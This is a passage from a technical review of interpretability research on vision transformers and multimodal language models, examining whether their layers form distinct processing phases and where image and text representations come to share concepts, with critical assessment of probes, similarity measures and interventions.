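| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
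| DINOv2, small | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks thus recover 96% of the base model's classification accuracy, and three recover 98%. (The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* gives 94% for two blocks.) Two blocks recover only 83% of the segmentation score, and even four blocks do worse than the small DINOv2 on both pixel tasks. Classification is a lenient test here because its probe uses the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, and averaging can cancel out errors in single patches.

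The repeated applications are also not quite identical, because a small extra network rescales the block's attention output, MLP output and final output based on the layer number. This rescaling raised the accuracy of the three-block Raptor by 2.5 points at an intermediate stage of its development, so it helped but was not the main reason for the result.

A Raptor block is a newly trained layer. Its success shows that one set of weights can approximate seven of DINOv2's layers, but those layers may still do different things. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) illustrate this distinction in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*. They trained a ViT from scratch with a single block applied 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary ViT-Base with ten times as many parameters, trained the same way. The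 gap was only 0.3 points in a larger pair of models but 10 points in a pair with narrower token vectors, so reuse on this scale needs a wide block.

This network applies the same weights at every step instead of using separate blocks, but its computation still has stages. A classifier applied to its output after each step was inaccurate for the first half of the steps and then improved sharply. The attention head that best located the main object did so most reliably around the middle steps, and became less reliable while classification kept improving. Since the weights don't change between steps, the stages must come from the changing activations.

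Byra and colleagues also removed 60% of the directions in one of the attention weight matrices. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose a separate set of directions to keep for each step, but about 23% when they kept the same set at every step. Assigning the separate sets to the wrong steps also lowered accuracy, so the same weights evidently serve different functions at different depths.

Being able to reuse a block is therefore weak evidence for a boundary between phases. Jacobs and colleagues built Raptors of DINOv2 with two, three and four blocks. A one-block Raptor would be a natural comparison. If it did nearly as well as the two-block version, the cut after layer 7 would have little functional meaning.

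### Testing the boundaries

Two of their controls do address the position of the cuts. The first used a ViT-Base fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They compared Raptors built with the max-cut runs to Raptors built with randomly drawn runs. The max-cut versions were often more accurate by over one standard deviation. That is a modest advantage, since about one in six random divisions would do as well if the results followed a normal distribution. With two blocks, they could have ranked the max-cut result against every alternative, because there are only 11 ways to cut 12 layers into two unbroken runs.

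The other control replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copy came from the same run of layers and collapsed when it came from a different run. This control uses DINOv2's original layers, so it tests more directly whether they are interchangeable. But layers in the same run are also closer together. With the cut after layer 7, two layers are 2.5 layers apart on average if they come from the same run and 6 apart if they come from different runs. A network that changed smoothly with depth would also lose less accuracy when the copy came from a nearer layer. Comparing swaps over equal distances, such as layers 6 and 7 against layers 7 and 8, would help distinguish the two explanations.

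In *Loop to Look Better*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a comparison less open to this objection. They modified the vision encoders of adapter-based models so that an image can pass through a window of layers up to four times. To choose the window, they used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of layers, then looked for runs of similar layers by eye. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose encoder has 32 layers, the runs were 1–15, 16–17, 18–31 and the last layer by itself. They then tried 14-layer windows in four positions and averaged the scores on three sets of questions about images.

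| Looped layers | Runs that the window touches | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 1–15 | 67.2 |
| 4–17 | 1–15 and 16–17 | 67.8 |
| 15–28 | 1–15, 16–17 and 18–31 | 63.2 |
| 18–31 | 18–31 | 68.5 |

Looping feeds the output of a window's last layer back into its first layer, which works only if the two layers can handle similar activations. All four windows are equally long, so the distance between their first and last layers cannot explain the low score of layers 15–28. Moving that window up by three layers raised the score by 5.3 points, and a version without looping scored 64.1. Gradual change across depth would be unlikely to produce such a dip between two window positions that score well.

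The result supports a boundary after layer 17 but not the one after layer 15, which the window 4–17 crosses with no apparent harm to its score. Ye and colleagues treat the low score as evidence for coherent phases in general, but a comparison of four windows in one encoder is not enough to establish that.

There is less evidence for CLIP. The Raptor and swapping experiments covered the base version of DINOv2 and ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, while SigLIP appeared only in the similarity comparison. Ye and colleagues included LLaVA-1.5, which uses a 24-layer CLIP encoder. The encoder's similarity map shows runs of similar layers at 1–11, 12–20 and 21–24. Looping layers 12–20 raised LLaVA-1.5's average score on eight benchmarks from 45.2 to 48.5, so applying CLIP's middle layers more than once can improve results. But the published comparison of window positions covers only Qwen2.5-VL, and no one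 has tested whether looping a window that crosses a boundary between runs would hurt performance in CLIP.

### How training affects the pattern

Some of the similarity between layers depends on stochastic depth, a training technique in which the network skips randomly chosen layers. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs from scratch on CIFAR-100 with different probabilities of skipping a layer. Up to a probability of 0.6, more skipping made the layers more similar and easier for a three-block Raptor to reproduce, and it improved the accuracy of both the ViT and the Raptor. Above 0.6, training became erratic, and they excluded those models.

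A plausible reason is that a layer has to work whether or not the layer before it is present, which favours layers that accept and produce similar activations. Two encoders of the same design could then differ in how clear their phases look because of one training setting.

Raptors reproduced the activations of untrained ViTs, which have random weights, better than those of trained ones. Reconstruction also got worse when a ViT began to overfit. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the block structure comes partly from the residual architecture and partly from learning. The results for untrained networks suggest that much of this structure comes from the architecture, and that low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence of learned phases.

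### CLS and patch tokens

A network's phases may also differ between tokens. Jacobs and colleagues measured how far each token's vector turns from one layer to the next in the largest DINOv2 model, which has four register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The registers turned slowly and the patch tokens somewhat faster. The CLS token made its sharpest turns in the late layers and settled into its final direction only in the last phase. The turning speeds tended to change abruptly at the phase boundaries found with max-cut.

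Late in the network, the patch tokens increasingly moved together. By the last phase, the updates were largely limited to about six dimensions, which limited how differently the patches could change. This may be related to the loss of boundary detail that Sanghavi found in the late patch tokens of another ViT.

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, DINOv2 uses 256 patch tokens but only one CLS token. An average over all tokens therefore mostly describes the patches, and a division into phases that fits them may not fit the CLS token. Byra and colleagues found that in their single-block network, the weight directions that mattered for the patches stayed fairly constant across the 12 steps, while those that mattered for the CLS token changed considerably. In the first MLP matrix, the CLS directions changed most around steps 8 and 9.

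The difference matters for CLIP because its ViT versions make zero-shot predictions from the CLS token. A boundary in the patch tokens would affect those predictions only through the information the CLS token later receives from the patches.

### Cliff, plateau and climb

Other researchers infer phases from how a measurement changes across layers. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measures how similar an image's patch tokens are to each other at each layer, in three sizes of ViT trained to classify ImageNet images. The paper describes a "cliff" where similarity drops at the start, a "plateau" where it stays low, and a "climb" where it rises in the last layers.

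In the 12-layer ViT-Base, the average cosine similarity between patches falls from 0.54 to 0.21 when the network adds the position vectors. It returns to 0.49 after layer 1, then stays between 0.21 and 0.25 from layer 2 to layer 9. In the last three layers it rises to 0.31, 0.46 and 0.69. This late rise is clear, and the other two models also show one. Setting the position vectors to zero reduced classification accuracy almost to chance. This confirms that the network needs them, but it doesn't show that adding them is a distinct phase.

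Krishna Kumar prefers a version of the measure that first subtracts the image's average patch vector. With this version, the smaller models have no late climb. Similarity in ViT-Small peaks at 0.084 in layer 7 and falls to 0.012 by the last layer. In ViT-Base it never exceeds 0.014 after the first block, and the paper reports a plateau of 12 layers, the whole network. Only the 24-layer ViT-Large ends much higher than it began, at 0.11.

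Arithmetic explains much of this plateau. After the subtraction, the 196 patch vectors of an image add up to zero. If they all have the same length, their average pairwise similarity must be −1/195, or about −0.005, whatever the image shows. Many of the plateau values lie between −0.005 and −0.003. The measure rises above this minimum when some patches are much farther from the average patch than others, so it can rise without the patches in general becoming more alike.

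Probes trained on the CLS token to predict the image class also improve faster partway through the network, but the change isn't sudden. In ViT-Base, accuracy increases at every layer, with the largest gains at layers 8 to 10 (11 to 12 points each, compared with 3 to 9 at earlier layers). Krishna Kumar also identifies a "pivot" at layers 9 to 11, where the CLS token becomes less central to the flow of attention. On the paper's scale, however, its centrality had already dropped from 0.502 at layer 1 to 0.007 at layer 9, and it fell by only another 0.003 after that.

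The paper stresses that ViT-Large needs about ten more layers than ViT-Base to reach the same probe accuracy of about 60%. ViT-Base reaches it at layer 9 of 12, and ViT-Large at layer 19 of 24. These are relative depths of 0.75 and 0.79, which are nearly the same.

### A dip in object detectors

Probe accuracy can also fall before it rises. *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) trained probes on two object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. Grounding DINO uses text as well as images, while DINO-DETR uses only images. (Neither is a version of DINOv2, despite the names.) The probes at each layer were trained to reproduce the detector's own predictions of boxes and classes.

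In both detectors, accuracy dropped through the intermediate layers and then rose sharply towards the end. Accuracy for classes followed this pattern only on datasets with many classes. Nandigramwar and colleagues call the sharp rise a phase transition and propose phases of extraction, reorganisation and refinement. They regard the pattern as a fundamental property of hierarchical learning.

Two detectors, one of which builds on the other, are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. A dip in a linear probe's accuracy shows that the predictions became harder to read linearly. The layers may have reorganised the information, as the researchers suggest, but the probes cannot show what the layers computed. The measurements also come from the decoder, which turns the image encoder's output into boxes and labels, so they are not evidence about phases in an image encoder. The position of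 the dip cannot be compared with the boundaries in DINOv2 or CLIP for the same reason.

### Whether the boundaries coincide

Dividing the layer number before each boundary by the total number of layers puts the results for image encoders on one scale. The table includes results from Vielhaben and colleagues, who compared clusters of patch activations in four 12-layer ViTs.

| Study | Encoder | What changes | Depth of the boundaries |
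|---|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues | CLIP, DINO, MAE | Clusters of patches | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Vielhaben and colleagues | Label-trained ViT | Clusters of patches | 0.75 |
| Krishna Kumar | Label-trained ViT-Base | Similarity between patches | About 0.75 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | DINOv2, three runs | Direction of tokens | 0.58 and 0.83 |
| Ye and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 (from CLIP) | CKA between layers | 0.46 and 0.83 |
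| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | CKA between layers | 0.42 and 0.96 |

Measures agree best on label-trained ViTs, where two unrelated ones change about three quarters of the way up. Most of the other encoders have a boundary nearer the middle. In CLIP, both the clusters and the CKA map place one at roughly half depth. But the agreement is loose, since the first boundary ranges from 0.42 to 0.68 of the network's depth, a span of about a quarter, across the six encoders that Ye and colleagues mapped. A boundary near the middle is also weaker evidence of distinct phases than one elsewhere, because the simple score for cuts puts one there even when a network changes smoothly.

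The late boundaries also vary. In five of the six maps, only the last layer is separate from the rest, which could reflect preparation of the output more than a phase of processing. In the sixth, for CLIP's encoder, the last four layers form a group.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found mostly gradual change in transformers. They checked whether images that are close together at one layer are also close together at another. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour at layer A and looked up how that neighbour ranks by distance at layer B:

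imbalance(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank at B of the nearest neighbour at A,

where N is the number of images. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 1,000 gives an imbalance of 0.2. A value near 0 means that the neighbours stay the same, and 1 means that the order is random.

In DINOv2, the imbalance relative to an early or a late layer grew almost in proportion to the distance from that layer, much as in the smooth six-layer example. The middle layer resembled more of the layers around it. A ViT trained on labels also changed smoothly, and its middle layers stayed similar to the later ones. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, changed irregularly from layer to layer. In iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel, all the layers were much alike.

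The gradual change in DINOv2 seems to conflict with the abrupt changes that Jacobs and colleagues found in a DINOv2 model of the same size. Both findings can be right, because the vectors can change direction sharply without a sharp change in how the network groups images. For example, rotating all the vectors together would change their directions but not the neighbours of each image. Rotation cannot explain every reported boundary, since CKA is also unaffected by rotations and still shows runs of similar layers in other encoders.

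Mahaut and Baroni also found that layers usually match best with layers at similar relative depths in other models, except in iGPT. This fits the similar timing in ViT-Base and ViT-Large, but it does not show that the encoders work in distinct phases, because two networks that both changed smoothly from edges to objects would also match best at similar depths.

What the late layers do also depends on training. Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a group with it, compared with 15% by chance. In the late layers, this share fell considerably in the two label-trained models but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A final phase that discards simple properties may therefore be typical of classifiers rather than of vision encoders in general. Simple properties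 can evidently persist in DINOv2's late layers, even though Dorszewski and colleagues found almost no colour neurons in its last layer.

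## Stages of image processing inside the language model

In an adapter-based model, the patch vectors that leave the adapter become image tokens in the language model. From here on, layer numbers refer to the language model, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

Each token in a causal language model can take in information only from the tokens before it. The image usually comes before the question, so the question tokens can draw on the image tokens but not the reverse. The model computes the first word of its answer from the vector of the last token in the prompt, so information about the image has to reach that token to affect that word. Some researchers follow the image tokens and others follow only the last token, which partly explains why they report different stages.

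### Four phases in a similarity curve

An early division into stages came mainly from one measurement. Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, compared the m image tokens with the n text tokens at each layer:

s = (1/mn) × sum over all pairs of cos(v_i, w_j)

Here v_i is the vector of an image token and w_j that of a text token. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another adapter-based model, s rose overall but changed direction three times. Wei and colleagues cut the curve at these turning points and proposed a role for each part:

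- **Alignment:** similarity rises in the first few layers, as the two kinds of token move into a common space.
- **Intra-modal encoding:** similarity dips, roughly from layer 3 to layer 10, while image tokens mix mainly with image tokens and words with words.
- **Inter-modal encoding:** similarity rises again as image and text mix.
- **Output preparation:** similarity falls in the last few layers, as the model prepares the next word.

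The later phases have some independent support. Wei and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens and measured the share of words from human captions that it recovered. This share rose from 0.1 at layer 10 to 0.39 at layer 32, then began to fall at about layer 33. (The LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP families include models with more than 32 layers.) Attention from the last text token to the rest of the prompt also grew through the middle and later layers, then dropped near the end.

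The evidence for intra-modal encoding is weaker. Image tokens resembled one another much more than they resembled text tokens, and text tokens also resembled one another more than they resembled image tokens, but this was not limited to the layers where the curve dips. Cosine similarity can also change without any exchange of information between tokens. Suppose an image token is (1, 0, 0) and a text token is (0, 1, 0), so their similarity is 0. If a layer adds (0, 0, 2) to both, their similarity rises to 0.8, although neither token has received information from the other.

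### Changing the question

A more controlled approach is to keep the pictures the same and change the prompt. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, showed models photographs of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the last token. They tested the probes on new photographs of the same breeds, with the prompt altered in one of three ways.

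| Change | Example | What stays the same | Reading of a drop in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature" | Meaning and answer | The layer combines the image with the exact wording |
| Object in question | "animal" becomes "plane" | Sentence structure | The layer represents what the question is about, or the answer |
| Answer format | yes/no becomes 1/0 | Question and decision | The layer represents the form of the answer |

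In LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of the prompt changes had much effect in layers 1 to 4, which Yu and Lee call the visual grounding stage. In the next layers, even small wording changes lowered accuracy, by about 40% at layer 13 when "show" became "feature". From layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded question but stayed low for the question about a plane. With the 1/0 format, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined. Yu and Lee conclude that layers 5 to 11 integrate the wording, layers 12 to 15 reason about the question, and layers 16 to 32 format the answer. They also give layer 13 as the end of the integration stage, so the boundary between integration and reasoning is approximate.

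LLaVA-NeXT, which has a related language model, showed much the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL, only layer 1 was insensitive to wording, integration lasted until about layer 10, and reasoning continued until about layer 20 of 28. Yu and Lee attribute the difference to the architecture of the language model. But Qwen2-VL also differs in its vision encoder and training data, so a comparison of three models cannot isolate the cause.

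The probes show which layers react to which part of the prompt, but the stage names imply more than that. A probe trained on one prompt can fail on another because the model represents the breed along a different direction, even if the breed is just as easy to decode. Training new probes on the altered prompts would show whether this happened. The early layers' insensitivity may also be a floor effect, since probe accuracy had only begun to rise there and had little room to fall.

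The term "reasoning" overstates what layers 12 to 15 do in this task, since the photographs all show dogs and the question asks only whether there is an animal, which makes the breed irrelevant. The best evidence for this stage is that the yes/no and 1/0 prompts produce similar activations in these layers before they diverge, as would be expected if the model had determined the answer but not yet its format.

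### Intrinsic dimension

Other studies measure how the tokens are arranged, without using questions. One such measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Similarly, each image token in a language model is a list of thousands of numbers, but the tokens may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

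One can estimate this number from distances between neighbours. If points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a small distance r of any point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r multiplies the count by 4 on a sheet and by 1,024 on a ten-dimensional surface. A common estimator needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and second-nearest neighbour (r₂):

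d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁),

where the sum runs over all N points. On a sheet, ln(r₂/r₁) averages 0.5, which gives d = 2. In ten dimensions the average is 0.1, because a point's closest neighbours are then at nearly the same distance. The estimate becomes less reliable when the dimension is high and the points are few.

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) tracked intrinsic dimension across the layers of several model families, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. It also measured how evenly the tokens' variation is spread over different directions, and how sharply each token's path turns from one layer to the next. All three measures settled after a short adjustment in the early layers for image tokens, but kept changing throughout the network for text tokens.

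*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Image tokens had a high cosine similarity from one layer to the next in layers 1 to 10, while text tokens changed drastically at layer 7. As in vision encoders, some of the image tokens' stability could come from the residual stream, because adding a layer's output to an already long vector barely changes its direction.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the stability affects the model's captions. They replaced the image tokens at a later layer with those from an earlier layer, left the text tokens alone, and ran the rest of the network. The captions hardly changed in meaning, however far apart the two layers were. When they replaced the text tokens instead, the captions got worse as the gap between the layers grew.

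The later layers evidently still read the image tokens when writing a caption, though that result suggests they can often use versions that the middle layers have not processed. When Ghosh and colleagues removed all image tokens after a chosen layer, captions became much worse unless the tokens had remained until late in the network. The tokens could be removed earlier without much harm to multiple-choice answers of a single token.

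### The abstraction region

In text-only models, researchers have used intrinsic dimension to help identify an "abstraction phase", a group of middle layers that represent meaning more than exact wording. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) looks for a corresponding region in models that accept images. It measures what can be read from the last token and what happens when the image is cut off, rather than estimating intrinsic dimension.

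The study's first measure, label overlap, is the share of a last-token vector's 30 nearest neighbours that come from images of the same class. The vectors came from multiple-choice questions about an image's class, each with ten options. The letters were shuffled, so "dog" might be option A for one image and option B for the next. Label overlap peaked at about 0.9 in the middle layers, then fell below 0.4 as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct answer.

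For other multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of linear probes trained to predict the correct answer levelled off at about that of the full model.

| Model | Layer where classes group best | Layer where the answer probe levels off | Relative depth of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 | 14 | About 0.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 14 | 16 | About 0.5 |
| OneVision-4B | 16 | 20 | About 0.6 |

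The logit lens became accurate only in later layers, so the answer was linearly readable from the last token before the output step could decode it. Palacios and colleagues infer that the remaining layers turn this answer into the letter the model outputs.

They also used two interventions to test which layers need the image. Attention knockout blocked the text tokens from attending to the image tokens in selected layers. Layer skipping did the same and also carried the image tokens past those layers unchanged. Applying layer skipping to the first six layers left average performance above 90% of normal in every model, on a scale where 0 is the score without the image. When they applied it to five layers at a time, performance fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision.

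Layer skipping, like the knockout, stops text tokens from attending to image tokens, so any extra damage it does must come from leaving the image tokens unprocessed. In OneVision, blocking this attention up to layer 12 did little harm, but also leaving the image tokens unprocessed in layers 6 to 12 did a great deal of harm. Those layers evidently prepare the image tokens for the text tokens to use later. In LLaVA, the two interventions did their damage at about the same depth, so there is no sign of a separate preparation stage. This fits the finding by Ghosh and colleagues that image tokens from different layers of LLaVA are largely interchangeable. The OneVision result suggests that their finding may not hold for that model.

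Palacios and colleagues then repeated instruction tuning, the training on questions and answers about images, but updated only some of the language model's layers. Training layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA achieved 98.8% of the performance of full training, while training the other 21 layers achieved 94.1%. Training layers 8 to 25 of OneVision achieved 100.4%, while training the same number of outer layers achieved 98.1%.

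These results show that the middle layers are a particularly good place to adapt the model, but the gaps are modest, and training the outer layers gives much of the same benefit. In OneVision, training the outer layers even gave slightly better captions. The middle region also has no fixed boundaries. The trained window covers half of OneVision's layers, while the similarity between matching image and text prompts peaks around layers 16 to 22.

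### Ten dimensions for ten images

The early stability of image tokens seems to conflict with a finding that image representations keep shrinking until layer 15. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) studied Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter language model with a vision encoder. Each prompt contained nine labelled images, three from each of three classes, and a tenth image to classify. The labels were invented words such as "Rud" and "Baz", so the model had to learn the classes from the examples.

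The researchers averaged the tokens of each image. For every layer, they then trained a linear projection from 3,072 numbers to 128 that brought images of the same class together and separated the classes. To count how many directions the projection really used, they computed its participation ratio:

effective dimension = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Each λ_i measures how strongly the projection weights one direction. Ten equal weights of 1 give 10² / 10 = 10. Two weights of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second direction contributes little.

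The effective dimension fell from 32 for the tokens entering the language model to about 10 at layer 15, with little change in classification accuracy. At layer 16, the class information appeared in about ten dimensions of a text token, the colon just before the missing label. Blocking that layer's attention from text to image tokens lowered the model's accuracy by 5.2 points. Removing the 15 strongest directions of the text projection after layer 16 lowered accuracy from 82.4% by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random directions lowered it by only 1.9 points. The model therefore uses these few directions to classify images.

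The drop from 32 to 10 dimensions describes a projection that separates classes, not the image tokens themselves, which can vary in many other ways. Accuracy also improved less than the drop suggests. With only the ten strongest directions, it was about 90% at layer 15, four points higher than for the tokens entering the model.

The effective dimension depends on the training data. It was 9.7 for projections trained only on textures and 6.6 for those trained only on aircraft. Increasing the number of images in the prompt from 10 to 17 raised it only to about 11, so the figure of ten is not simply due to the prompt containing ten images.

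The compression seems to depend on comparisons between images. De Senneville and colleagues identified 2% of the attention heads that appeared to carry it out. When they stopped image tokens from attending to other images through these heads, the ten-dimensional advantage disappeared. The result may not apply to ordinary questions about a single image, where there are no other images to compare.

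The apparent conflict with Ghosh and colleagues comes from using "dimension" in two senses. Intrinsic dimension describes how the tokens are spread out, while the participation ratio here describes which directions help tell classes apart, so intrinsic dimension can stay constant while the participation ratio shrinks.

### Steering Gemma 3

If different kinds of concept affect the output at different depths, a single set of stages would be too simple. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this with steering directions in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the differences between their last-token activations. They then added this average to the activations at one layer at a time and measured how closely the generated text matched the concept.

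In the versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, the most effective layer depended on the type of concept:

| Type of concept | Example | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Cat | One peak in the middle, another at the end |
| Visual style | Cartoon | Spread across the network |
| Emotion | Happiness | Middle |
| Abstract concept | Justice | Late |

Deng and colleagues interpret the middle peak for entities as visual recognition and the late peak as continued refinement. They suggest that the model assembles abstract concepts only shortly before it writes its answer. However, steering may work best at a different layer from the one where a concept forms, because a vector added near the end can directly favour certain output words, with few layers left to counteract it. A concept could therefore be readable in the middle layers but easiest to steer in later ones.

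Steering also worked better for some types of concept than for others. Averaged over six models, steering at the best layer produced the intended concept in 75% of cases for emotions and 59% for entities, but only 25% for abstract concepts. The location of the best layer is therefore less informative for abstract concepts, since steering there usually failed.

Deng and colleagues also conclude that entities are localised in a few layers while abstract concepts are distributed across the network. Their uniformity index is 1 when steering works equally well at every layer and close to 0 when the effect is concentrated in one layer. Its average for entities and abstract concepts depends greatly on the measure of the effect.

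| Effect of steering | Entities | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| How often the text names the concept | 0.071 | 0.429 |
| Similarity of the text to the concept | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Rise in the score of the concept's word | 0.932 | 0.942 |

Only the first measure shows a large difference between the two types. Both are concentrated in a few layers by the second measure and spread across nearly all layers by the third. These figures come from the same vectors in the same models, so whether a concept looks localised depends partly on the measure.

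### Common stages and separate ones

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the best model for comparison because several groups have studied it. Yu and Lee place the change from reasoning to answer formatting after layer 15. In experiments by Palacios and colleagues, linear probes could fully read the answer at layer 14, while the logit lens matched them only in later layers. The tasks and tests differ, but both results put the change near the middle of the network. The results are not fully independent, since both come from linear probes on the last token.

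Good evidence supports a coarse sequence in which information from the image reaches the last token, the answer becomes readable there, and the remaining layers convert it into an output word. Interventions that block access to the image have the most effect before or around the middle layers, which supports the first step. The change comes later in some models, at about 0.6 of the depth in OneVision and 0.7 in Qwen2-VL, so a layer number from LLaVA is a poor guide to other models.

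The proposed early stages match the intervention results much less well. Models keep most of their performance when the first six layers have no access to the image, so neither the alignment that Wei and colleagues describe in the first layers nor the visual grounding that Yu and Lee describe needs to happen there. Layers 6 to 12 of OneVision do resemble the intra-modal encoding phase, since they process the image before information from it reaches the text. But the interventions show no such separation in LLaVA, one of the two models from which Wei and colleagues derived the phase.

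The results from Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 add no stages to this sequence. The compression to ten dimensions ends near the point where the class information moves to the text tokens, but it occurs in prompts with many images. The steering peaks show where a concept most easily changes the text, not where the model processes the image.

Some of the variation comes from differences between models. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) split the activations of image tokens into statistically independent directions, some of which responded to object categories and others to positions in the image. Models differed in how common each kind was at each depth. Deng and colleagues likewise found similar steering patterns in the two sizes of Gemma 3 but different ones in other model families. How the image enters the model also matters. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026),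 image tokens placed in the prompt gradually moved towards the text representations, while image features inserted separately at many layers did not.

Even the change near the middle is probably gradual. Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens after various layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, then trained each version to imitate the original model. Captions recovered more fully when the tokens were removed at later layers, with no sudden jump at any layer.

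## The depth at which images and text share concepts

Image tokens pass through the same language-model layers as word tokens, but a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" don't necessarily produce similar activations. Researchers disagree about the depth at which the activations become similar. Some place it about two thirds of the way through the language model, and others place it at the first layer.

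Part of the disagreement comes from what "sharing a concept" means. Researchers use three main tests:

- A layer of one model predicts a layer of another. A linear map, fitted on some image–caption pairs, has to turn image activations into caption activations (or the reverse) for new pairs.
- An image and a word activate the same latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).
- Someone can build an image whose activation points along the word's direction.

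Two models can pass the prediction test even if they represent "dog" along unrelated directions, because the fitted map can turn one direction into the other. The SAE and image-building tests are stricter in this respect, since the image has to activate directions that the language model already uses for text. But one successful image is enough to pass the image-building test, and that image may not look like any ordinary photograph.

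### Mapping between separately trained models

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, applied the prediction test to models that had never been connected. They ran 1,000 photographs through DINOv2, which trained only on images, and the captions through language models that trained only on text. For each pair of layers, they then looked for the matrix W that minimises

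‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖².

X contains one model's activations, with a row for each item, and Y contains the other's. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new items, averaged over all the numbers in an activation. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about 0.

Scores were low in the earliest layers of both kinds of model and rose through the middle and late layers. They also depended on which model's layers were used to predict the other's. Even early language layers predicted late vision layers well, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well. He and colleagues conclude that language models abstract away from surface form at an earlier layer than vision models do.

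A simpler explanation requires no abstraction by the language model. A caption already names the objects in the picture, so averaging its token vectors at an early layer gives something close to a list of its words, which could predict a late vision layer that groups images by object. Consistent with this explanation, scrambling the words of the captions did not significantly lower the language-to-vision score in the main experiments. Scrambling did lower the score in three other families of language model, so word order carries some of the information there.

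Changes to the images had clearer effects. Removing the objects or the background lowered the scores, while rotating the image by 15 degrees did not, and converting it to grayscale had little or no effect. The shared information is therefore more about what the scene contains than how it looks. DINOv2 was trained on altered views of the same images, which probably explains some of this robustness.

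Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, measured the correspondence without fitting a map. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and counted how many of each image's ten nearest images had captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. The best match, between layer 21 of 24 in the vision model DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B, had an overlap of 0.143. That is about 1.4 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Two vision models compared with each other reached an overlap of 0.538. The final layers never gave the best match.

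CLIP's image and text vectors scored only 0.199 on the same data, although CLIP is trained directly to make the vectors of matching images and captions similar. On two datasets with more informative captions, the best pairs of separately trained models scored higher than CLIP. Neighbour overlap evidently measures whether two models group things similarly, not whether the vectors of an image and its caption point in the same direction.

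Some similarity scores also rise with model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater width or depth can raise these scores even when the representations are no more similar. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remained.

These results help explain why a small adapter can connect a vision encoder to a language model, since an adapter is itself a fitted map. They also suggest a mismatch, because late vision layers correspond best to fairly late language layers, but an adapter sends the encoder's output into the language model's first layer.

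### A frozen language model with a trained adapter

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for this mismatch directly in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They joined a CLIP encoder to Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because Gemma 2 stayed frozen, it could not develop new directions for images, so existing SAEs trained on its text activations still described its concepts accurately.

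At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues applied the SAE to the 256 image tokens and measured three things:

- how far the SAE's reconstruction was from the original activation
- what fraction of the latents were active
- whether the most active latents matched the picture

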